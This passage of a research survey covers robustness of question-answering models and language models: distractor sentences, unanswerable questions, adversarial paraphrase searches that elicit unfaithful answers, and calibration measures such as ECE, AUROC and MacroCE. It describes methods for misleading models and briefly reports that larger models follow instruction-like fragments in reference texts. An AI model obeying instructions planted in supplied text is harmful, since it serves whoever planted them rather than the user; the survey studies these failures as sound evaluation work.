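Jia and Liang's results are now mostly of historical interest because the models they tested scored far below today's language models on ordinary questions. Later models resisted distractors better but were still misled by them. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 answered 250 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Adding two plausible fake paragraphs lowered its F1 from 87.1 to 79.9, and adding four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0.

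Newer models can still lose far more than this. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied widely on the three datasets that involve answering from supplied documents.

| Dataset | No distractor | Random document | Distractor resembling the question |
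|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |

Random documents did little harm, so the extra length can't explain the collapse on the first two datasets. Resemblance to the question mattered, as it did in 2017, but how easily even one model was distracted varied by dataset. Resemblance made almost no difference on SealQA. On MultihopRAG, distractors that lowered Gemini's score by 51 points lowered that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by less than five.

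The test may also have a validity problem. Lee and colleagues filtered their distractors so that none would help a model find the answer, but this doesn't ensure that the original answer is still correct. A distractor that states a false answer outright creates a conflict between two documents, and a model may have no basis for choosing between them.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) is the closest current counterpart to AddSent, and has a better check that the added text leaves the right answer unchanged. It added one irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice medical cases to draw models towards a particular wrong option. In one case the right answer was "smudge cells", and the added sentence was about an aunt whose parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. A Llama model switched to "teardrop cells". Two PhD students at a medical school independently read 100 of the altered cases and found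 none in which the sentence changed the right answer. Nine open models nevertheless lost 19 to 32 percentage points of accuracy and chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as before.

Recognising a distractor didn't always help. In the parrot case, the model called the bird a red herring in its written reasoning and then used it as a clue anyway. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information changed their accuracy by half a point or less. The largest of these models has only 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the leading systems would do. Hong and colleagues also tried up to eight candidate sentences per wrong option on a separate model and kept the one that misled it most. On an older set of medical distractors without this selection, the same nine models lost 7 to 13 points.

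Unrelated text can also do some damage without suggesting a wrong answer, as AddCommon did. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how a preceding sentence changes a model's raw score for "Berlin" as the continuation of "The capital of Germany is". A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered the score by 2.6, and a sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, apparently because it gave an example of the kind of answer required. In a reading test, a sentence like that could mislead a model because it adds a rival answer to the passage. However, a lower score needn't change the final answer, and the five models they studied are old and have at most about 8 billion parameters.

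Larger models aren't always more robust. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested models on reference texts containing stray fragments that look like instructions, and larger models were more likely than smaller ones to follow them. The larger models were better at recognising instructions, but they treated part of the text as an instruction from the user, which is a different mistake from confusing two names.

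### Questions the passage does not answer

SQuAD 2.0 is still in use, and language models now do far better on it. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) cites an earlier result of 18.12% exact match for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which kept answering questions it should have declined. In the paper's own test of 10,000 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.66%. These two models answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the questions labelled unanswerable, while open models without extra training answered between 28.9% and 51.1%.

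Those low rates may overstate the mistakes of the best models. If the seven mislabelled questions in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample of 100 are typical, a perfect reader would answer about 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable, and the benchmark would count each answer as an error. Sekharan and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-6 Luna, the disputed answers with their passages and questions but without the labels, and it accepted more than 90% of the answers. That doesn't prove the labels wrong, because GPT-6 Luna may have overlooked the same changed words as the model that gave the answers. But SQuAD 2.0 can no longer measure the best models' remaining errors precisely.

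Models fail more often on reading tests built in other ways. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from some multiple-choice reading questions, so the model should have declined to answer them. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for 21% of these questions on RACE, a collection of English exam questions, and for 17% on QuALITY, another reading dataset. Qwen models did so for 90 to 100%. The same experiment also showed that some questions depend little on the passage. With the passage removed, Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 67% of the ordinary RACE questions right, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

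How a question becomes unanswerable also matters. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) distinguishes questions that the passage doesn't support, as in SQuAD 2.0, from those made unanswerable by removing a necessary document or replacing it with misleading ones. *CLADE* (2026) found that partial evidence is harder for models to handle than none. Its three main models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions with and without a page of text. Compared with having no page, they declined 28.5 percentage points more questions when the page had no information about the answer, and 14.7 points more when it gave only the answer's broader category.

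In one example, all five models in the wider comparison picked a particular kind of bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 1.00. The format contributed to this. In a check on 120 questions where models could write their own answers, none produced an exact answer from such a page, and they gave the broader category in 17.5% to 45% of cases.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) generated new tests by making controlled changes to the wording of supplied texts, partly because models can memorise public benchmarks. Of the more than 30 models evaluated, even the leading ones correctly refused less than half the time when the evidence was spread over several documents, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning did better. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reported that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining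 to answer. Its 20 datasets include many questions without a passage, such as those with false premises, so this result is less relevant to reading comprehension. Both studies predate the models that did so well on SQuAD 2.0.

A program that never answered would score perfectly on unanswerable questions, so *DeclineCraft* (2026) also measured how often models attempted questions that did have answers. Each model received text from a single search.

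| Model | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks better in the first column and worse in the second. Some of the difference between the models may just reflect how readily each one answers, much like the threshold in BERT.

Most of these benchmarks are also limited as tests of over-stability because, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out, their unanswerable questions usually have no answerable counterpart. If a model answers one, we know it made an error, but not whether it overlooked a particular change. That paper's own puzzles come in pairs, in which the unanswerable version is the solvable one with a single example deleted. The definition of over-stability requires this kind of comparison, and so did Welbl and colleagues' search.

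### Success rates and ordinary use

A single valid example can show that a model has a fault. If a model is asked when Tuvalu withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord and answers with the date the passage gives for the United States, it has not used the country's name properly. It is much harder to estimate from such an example how often the model would make this mistake for people who aren't trying to provoke it.

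One reason is that a search gets many attempts at each question. Suppose a model misses a random change of name only 2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding at least one change that the model misses would be $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%, with 32 attempts and over 99% with 256. Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, the search's success rate against BERT would have risen from 34% with 32 candidates to about 96% with 256, but Welbl and colleagues found only 54.7%, even with additional rounds of swaps. The model seems to miss many different name changes on some questions and almost none on others. An average frequency would hide that difference, and it can't be calculated from the success rate anyway.

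Tests with less selection come closer to measuring how often models fail. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, and it lowered the sixteen models' scores by about ten points less than AddSent did. But every passage in AddOneSent ends with a sentence written to resemble the question, and we don't know how often ordinary passages contain a sentence that resembles the question. Search results about several companies with similar products probably would, while an encyclopedia article about a single building might not.

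Before settling on swaps, Welbl and colleagues searched a large collection of existing questions for ones that would make the model repeat its answer with higher probability, but this rarely worked. This is limited evidence that most unrelated questions are harmless, at least for BERT. It is less informative about the slightly wrong questions a user might ask after confusing two treaties or misremembering a date, which are the cases where an over-stable model would give a wrong answer that looks right.

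## Tests that change the wording and keep the meaning

To test for over-sensitivity, researchers reword a question, keep the passage the same and check whether the model's answer changes. The right answer stays the same, so nobody has to write a new one. The main difficulty is making sure that the two questions mean the same thing, since the test only works if they do.

### Turning single failures into rules

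Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, began by looking for a paraphrase that changes a model's answer to one particular question. Their program translates the question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many candidate paraphrases. It scores each candidate $x'$ against the original $x$:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

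Here $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip turns $x$ into $x'$, and $P(x \mid x)$ is the probability that it returns the question unchanged. Dividing the first by the second makes scores comparable between questions, because when a question has many good paraphrases, each gets a smaller share of the probability. The program tries candidates on the model until the answer changes or the score drops below a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set using crowdworkers' judgements.

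The program then turns individual failures into search-and-replace rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" changes the model's answer, the rule could replace every "What" with "Which", or only a "What" that comes before a noun. The program discards any rule that it estimates keeps the meaning less than 90% of the time. The broader rule fails this check because it also produces questions like "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, the program picks a set that changes many different answers, and a person checks the list.

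Ribeiro and colleagues found these rules for BiDAF on SQuAD:

| Rule | Example of a reworded question | Change in the answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "?" becomes "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| "What is" becomes "What's" | What's the NASUWT? | "Trade unions" to "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | "nervous breakdown" to "relations" | 1% |

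The percentages are shares of all the questions BiDAF had answered correctly, including those a rule doesn't apply to. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so the 3% for doubling the question mark is close to the true failure rate. But the failure rate among questions that contain "What is" must be higher than 2%.

These rates are low, but the examples are unusually convincing because adding a second question mark can't change what a question means. Some of the changed answers are only partly wrong, though. When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", the model's answer shrank from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct".

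### A true synonym against a near neighbour

If models treat words with similar vectors as synonyms, they should perform better when a word is replaced with one that has a similar vector than with a real synonym. Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek (2018), in *Are you tough enough?*, compared the two on SQuAD. They found the most important word in a question using LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output, and replaced it with a synonym checked by human annotators, its nearest neighbour in GloVe, or a random word. In "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?", the three replacements for "people" were "citizens", "those" and "random".

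| Model | Nearest neighbour | True synonym | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | 69% | 64% | 43% |
| BiDAF | 70% | 65% | 48% |
| QANet | 72% | 70% | 51% |

The table gives the share of questions on which each model still gave the original answer. All three models did slightly better with the neighbour than with the synonym. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because there were only 500 questions of each kind and the three versions often altered different words.

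In 37% of the neighbour swaps, the new word was an antonym or otherwise seriously changed the meaning. Keeping the original answer to these questions is usually a mistake, though it counts as a success in the table. DrQA kept the original answer to 63% of them, but lost the right answer on 36% of the questions with true synonyms. The same model was therefore both over-stable and over-sensitive on closely matched tests.

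### Paraphrases from a search engine

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DuReader_robust*, built a Chinese dataset from questions that people typed into the Baidu search engine and passages from the search results. The paraphrases are also real user questions, not artificial rewordings. A program searched Baidu's logs for questions with the same meaning, and crowdworkers removed the false matches. One passage explains that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT correctly answered "opaque amber" when asked which was more expensive, but wrongly answered "clear amber" when asked which had the higher price. The second question also named the two kinds in the opposite order.

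To measure this, Tang and colleagues used the different prediction ratio:

$$\text{DPR} = \frac{\text{question pairs that receive two different answers}}{\text{all question pairs}}$$

Suppose a model answers 250 pairs and changes its answer on 50 of them, a ratio of 20%. If 30 changes are from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right and 10 from one wrong answer to another, the model loses a net 20 correct answers, and its accuracy falls by only 8 points. The ratio therefore includes changes that don't show up in the accuracy score.

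BERT's ratio was 22.7%, compared with 19.9% for ERNIE, a similar model from Baidu, and 16.4% for a large version of RoBERTa. The models changed their answers more often when the paraphrase shared fewer words with the original. In a sample of 100 pairs, ERNIE changed its answer on 1 of the 8 that differed only in word order, 6 of the 35 with synonyms, and 7 of the 30 where content words were added or removed. The last kind of edit is also the most likely to alter the meaning slightly.

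The dataset has two other difficult subsets. Questions in the over-stability subset resemble a misleading part of the passage, which works much like an AddSent distractor but is in the original text. For example, a passage gives the times needed to walk and to drive three kilometres, and the question asks about driving in words that closely match the sentence about walking. The generalisation subset covers school subjects, such as mathematics and chemistry, and financial reports. The table gives F1 scores.

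| Model | Ordinary test questions | Over-sensitivity | Over-stability | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.9 | 69.3 | 38.4 | 50.2 |
| ERNIE | 80.5 | 73.9 | 38.3 | 52.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.2 | 75.2 | 47.0 | 61.7 |

The models lost 7 to 12 points on paraphrases, 22 to 31 on unfamiliar subjects and 37 to 42 on misleading passages. The subsets were filtered differently, so these drops don't show that over-stability is a worse problem than over-sensitivity. Tang and colleagues kept a question about a misleading passage only if ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong. They applied a similar filter to half of the paraphrases, keeping those that changed one of these models' answers, but didn't filter the questions on unfamiliar subjects. Filtering made the paraphrases harder, so it can't explain why the models did better on them than on unfamiliar subjects.

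If half the paraphrases changed an answer from ERNIE or RoBERTa, the two models' ratios should add up to at least 50%, but they add up to 36%. Tang and colleagues must have evaluated different models from the ones they used as filters, or compared answers differently in the two steps. If the models differed only in their training run, some of these failures may be specific to one trained copy of a model.

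### Rewording questions about a fixed text

Language models now often answer questions in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Rewording the question can change which documents the system retrieves. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, kept the documents fixed, so any change in the answer had to come from the model.

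Two questions counted as equivalent only if each entailed the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checked this, and also checked whether each answer was faithful, meaning that the supplied text supported it. A search for damaging rewordings generates new versions of a question, tests how the model being tested responds to them and keeps the versions that do the most harm. Some searches used that model's internal calculations or probabilities, while others used only its answers.

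Sharma and colleagues tested five open models with at most 8 billion parameters and five commercial ones, using 100 examples from each of three datasets. FailSafeQA has long financial documents, ANAH-v2 covers general topics, and the part of FaithEval they used has deliberately false texts. The table shows the percentage of faithful answers from the commercial models before and after the search that was generally more effective against them.

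| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 → 84 | 100 → 86 | 86 → 48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98 → 72 | 100 → 78 | 84 → 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 → 72 | 100 → 76 | 72 → 22 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96 → 82 | 100 → 90 | 92 → 38 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98 → 46 | 100 → 60 | 82 → 36 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 50% for GPT-5-mini, is its fall of 50 percentage points on FaithEval. GPT-5-chat fell by 54 points on the same dataset. FaithEval is especially demanding because a model has to answer from the text even when the text contradicts what the model has learned, and rewording may make it return to what it learned. On the other two datasets, GPT-5-mini lost 22 and 24 points.

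The results also depend heavily on the search. A different search lowered GPT-5-mini's score on FaithEval only to 48. Among the open models, replacing individual words turned at most 27% of faithful answers into unfaithful ones, and often none. Adding up to three tokens after the question was much more effective, with a success rate of up to 82%. In one case, a stray "A" after a question about an earthquake led the model to list four options and choose one, as if the question were multiple-choice. Sharma and colleagues say that adding tokens isn't strictly comparable with the other methods, since it doesn't reword anything.

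For the search in the table, a language model classified 23% of the unfaithful answers as refusing, hedging or claiming that information was missing, and 29% as faulty reasoning. In one FaithEval text, chickens in Wyoming become healthier after farmers get rid of the local hawks. When asked what would most likely happen next, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly said that diseases would decrease. When asked for "the most probable subsequent event", it said it was unable to answer. This is over-sensitivity, but a refusal is less likely to mislead a user than a made-up answer.

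Sharma and colleagues found no general relationship between a model's size and how easily rewording misled it. But they focused on small, fast models and left open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

### One paraphrase or the worst of many

Sharma and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on faithfulness, but a search can miss even worse wordings. As with Welbl and colleagues' search, the success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording causes a failure.

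Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built an ordinary test and a deliberately difficult one from SQuAD. For the ordinary test, they trained a network to paraphrase questions and kept 1,062 paraphrases that two annotators both considered equivalent to the original. They didn't use any reading-comprehension model to choose them. For the difficult test, they rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. The table compares F1 scores on the original and reworded questions.

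| Model | Ordinary paraphrases | Paraphrases aimed at a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |

According to one passage, *Doctor Who* episodes "have been televised since 1963" and filming for high-definition television (HDTV) started with a 2009 special. The model answered 2009 when asked in what year the programme began being shown in HDTV, but 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The second question shares "since" and "televised" with the wrong part of the passage, so a keyword matcher would make the same mistake. Keyword matching can therefore cause severe over-sensitivity when a paraphrase shares words with the wrong part of the passage. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 56 questions, but it is far larger than the drop of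 2 to 3 points from ordinary paraphrases.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, found a similar contrast in newer models, although they asked factual questions without supplying a passage. One of their paraphrasing models wrote five versions of each question from the SimpleQuestions dataset that GPT-5 had answered correctly. A single paraphrase led to a wrong answer 9.8% of the time, and at least one of the five did so for 25.3% of the questions. If the errors were independent, the second figure would be about 40%, so the failures seem to be concentrated on certain questions, as they were in Welbl and colleagues' search. An ordinary user would probably see an error rate below 9.8%, because Yu and colleagues trained the paraphraser to produce wordings that cause errors.

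Other studies also tested models without a passage, but used paraphrases that weren't designed to cause errors. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. *RoParQ* (2025) reported that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases, but not fully consistent. Without a passage, a model may fail because the new wording makes a fact harder to recall, which is a different problem from misreading a text.

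Among reading comprehension tests, the unfiltered half of DuReader_robust's paraphrases is probably the closest to ordinary use, because people typed both versions of each question for their own purposes. Tang and colleagues report only a combined result for the two halves.

### Who decides that two wordings mean the same?

Replacing words with entries from a synonym list is the simplest way to reword a question, but it can change the question's meaning. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that methods using WordNet neglected differences between the senses of a word. Across four common ways of choosing substitutes, a large fraction of the new words were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. This is relevant to Zhou and colleagues, who tested their method on questions with synonyms swapped in.

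Researchers often filter substitutions by scoring how similar the new text is to the original, and the results can depend heavily on how strict the filter is. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the filters on two leading synonym-substitution methods to match human judgement, and the methods' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

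Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their word-replacement searches. With a loose similarity threshold, the search changed a Gemma model's answer every time, but only 6.7% of attempts also passed the entailment check. With a very strict threshold, 80% of attempts changed the answer and 20% passed. Without the check, the looser search would have looked more powerful.

Several studies had people check the automatic methods.

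| How the researchers produced or checked rewordings | What people thought of them |
|---|---|
| Back-translation score (Ribeiro and colleagues) | experts accepted an average of 8.7 out of 20 rules for questions about images, and 17.3 out of 20 for film reviews |
| Paraphrasing network with a similarity filter (Gan and Ng) | 78% of ratings said the meaning was the same |
| Retrieval from search logs (Tang and colleagues) | about 98% of matches were correct, according to Baidu's own checks |
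| Language-model judge (Sharma and colleagues) | two annotators agreed with 82% and 89% of its "equivalent" verdicts |

The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Still, back-translation did badly on image questions, even though every rule had passed a filter requiring the program to score its rewrites as equivalent 90% of the time. The filter missed changes of preposition, such as a rule that replaced "on" with "in" and so turned "What is on?" into "What is in?" The search logs did best, perhaps because people had written the questions themselves, but only a company that has such logs can use this method.

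Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two annotators scored 0.63 with each other, and 0.68 and 0.64 with the language model. The model was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but people often disagreed about whether two questions were equivalent. Judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people tended to disagree that substituted words preserved the meaning, although the papers proposing those substitutions had suggested otherwise. The study attributed the difference mainly to how the text was shown to the judges and what they were asked to decide.

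Searching for failures makes these errors more serious. A rewording that accidentally changes the meaning is more likely to change the answer, so a search will tend to select invalid rewordings. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found signs of this when texts were judged as positive or negative. Swapping in a synonym left people's judgement the same for 85% of the original texts, but for only 71% of the texts that a search had picked out as vulnerable. Invalid rewordings could likewise be more common among Sharma and colleagues' successful attacks than in their overall sample.

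Some of their published examples are doubtful. One rewording turned "the total number of shares" into "the total number per share", which is a different quantity. Another changed "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" to "What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" The passage says that the Yangsan Fault was suspected first, that Korea's weather agency then blamed another fault, and that a research institute disagreed with the agency. MiniMax M2.1 answered the first question correctly and declined to answer the second, which counted as a failure. But without the word "initial", the passage arguably supports no single answer.

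The language-model judge could easily miss this problem because its input included the two questions but not the passage. A better check would be to have people answer the reworded questions from the passage. Jia and Liang ran an equivalent check for AddSent.

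## Measurements of how well confidence matches correctness

Researchers measure how well confidence matches correctness by grouping many answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. They need many answers because even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, so one such mistake doesn't show that a model is over-confident.

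### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of this comparison is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For the answers $B_m$ in bin $m$, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

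Each bin's gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in it. Here are ten invented answers in two bins.

| Bin | Confidence of correct answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.48, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first bin holds four answers and the second holds six, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28.

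ECE doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. This model is under-confident in the first bin and over-confident in the second. Many studies therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten answers were in one bin, the two gaps would partly cancel and the ECE would be 0.20.

### When a low error hides useless confidence

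Another model could give the same ten answers with a confidence of 0.5 for each. Five are correct, so its ECE is 0, but its confidence can't be used to tell which five.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The correct answer has higher confidence in 17 of the table's 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.68. The model that always reports a confidence of 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUROC can't detect over-confidence by itself, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values and would stay the same if they were all halved.

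The difference matters in practice because the most common repair for over-confidence, temperature scaling, can lower ECE without making confidence more informative. It divides a model's scores $z$ by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\text{confidence in answer } j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

If two candidate answers have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a confidence of 0.88 at temperature $\tau = 1$ and 0.73 at $\tau = 2$. The candidates stay in the same order, so the model's answers don't change. Researchers choose the temperature using a separate set of questions.

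Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, tested temperature scaling on a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses BERT to mark an answer in them. The system answered 32.9% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.271 to 0.040. On questions from another dataset, HotpotQA, it answered only about a quarter correctly, and after scaling every answer had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5. Users could tell from these scores that the system was unreliable, but not which answers to believe.

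Si and colleagues proposed a different measure, MacroCE. It takes the average shortfall from 1 among correct answers and the average confidence among wrong ones, and then averages the two:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\text{mean of } (1-\text{confidence}) \text{ if correct} + \text{mean confidence if wrong}\Bigr)$$

On Natural Questions, temperature scaling lowered MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425. Si and colleagues got a larger improvement by basing confidence on whether the model gave the same answer at several points during its training. In the invented example, MacroCE is 0.46 for the first model and 0.50 for the one that always reports a confidence of 0.5, so the first model scores better, the reverse of their order under ECE.

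MacroCE is also biased, toward confidence near 0 or 1. A model that reports 0.7 confidence on each of a set of equally uncertain questions and gets 70% of them right also scores 0.50, even though its confidence is accurate. MacroCE is therefore better at showing whether confidence separates right from wrong answers than whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

### Answering only above a threshold

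In selective answering, a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and coverage is the share of questions it answers. With a threshold of 0.95, the first invented model would answer two of its ten questions and get both right. At 0.90 it would answer four and get three right, and at 0.80 it would answer six and get three right. The model that always reports 0.5 would answer either every question or none, depending on the threshold.

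Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested how well confidence matches correctness in a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, including news stories and trivia. They also trained a calibrator, a small separate program that predicts whether BERT's answer is right, using BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The calibrator's training examples came from SQuAD and from a dataset that was not in the test.

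| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

BERT's own probabilities predicted correctness poorly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracies on different datasets. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. BERT was under-confident on SQuAD because its training data gave one reference answer per question while the test accepted several.

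Grading also explained some of the calibrator's apparent over-confidence. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident trivia answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits its calibration on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and applies it to Natural Questions without refitting. The paper notes that this calibration gives no guarantee about error rates on a different dataset.

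### Token probabilities and confidence stated in words

A language model's confidence can come from its token probabilities or from a statement such as "I am 90% sure". The method in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) samples many answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that an answer's probability isn't split among its different wordings. If seven of ten samples name New York in any form, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7.

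Another method asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of the next word. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, define confidence as

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

This still uses token probabilities, although the question is in words. But when a model writes "90%", the figure is part of its output and needn't match any of the probabilities behind that output. Researchers often have to use stated figures because companies with the most advanced closed models generally don't release their token probabilities, as Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*.

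Calibration error can depend heavily on how a model's confidence is obtained. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared methods on six open models using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked for the models' confidence in each of the four options. In the normal chat format, the average ECE was 0.29 using the probability of the word "true", 0.61 using stated percentages and 0.50 using phrases such as "very high". These errors are large partly because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that endorses every option does very badly. Earlier work they cite found stated confidence to be better calibrated than answer probabilities in chat models, so neither source is always better.

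### Answering with and without documents

Xie and colleagues asked five open models TriviaQA questions, first with no supporting text and then with up to five retrieved documents, which might or might not contain the answer. They measured confidence with the yes-or-no method.

| Model | Accuracy without → with documents | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% → 73% | 0.255 → 0.158 | 0.829 → 0.863 |
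| Qwen3 30B | 73% → 83% | 0.181 → 0.124 | 0.859 → 0.835 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% → 70% | 0.411 → 0.244 | 0.775 → 0.819 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 80% | 0.231 → 0.148 | 0.814 → 0.831 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61% → 75% | 0.315 → 0.164 | 0.748 → 0.768 |

The documents lowered every model's ECE, but AUROC rose by less than 0.05 and fell for one model. The models made fewer mistakes with the documents, but their confidence scores were only slightly better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

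### The effect of reward-based training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers with the same likelihood loss as before. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

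Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes over-confidence. Likelihood training can cause it too, but it pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning has no such target, so if one answer earns a slightly higher reward than another, repeated updates can keep raising its probability until it is close to 1.

To test the argument, they further trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same data with each method. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

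| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best. The paper's abstract also states that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered ECE, which is an improvement, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative.

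The experiment gives stronger evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reinforcement learning damaged it. The original Qwen3 model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiment included no earlier version for comparison. The supervised training also covered all seven test tasks and the yes-or-no question used to measure confidence, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

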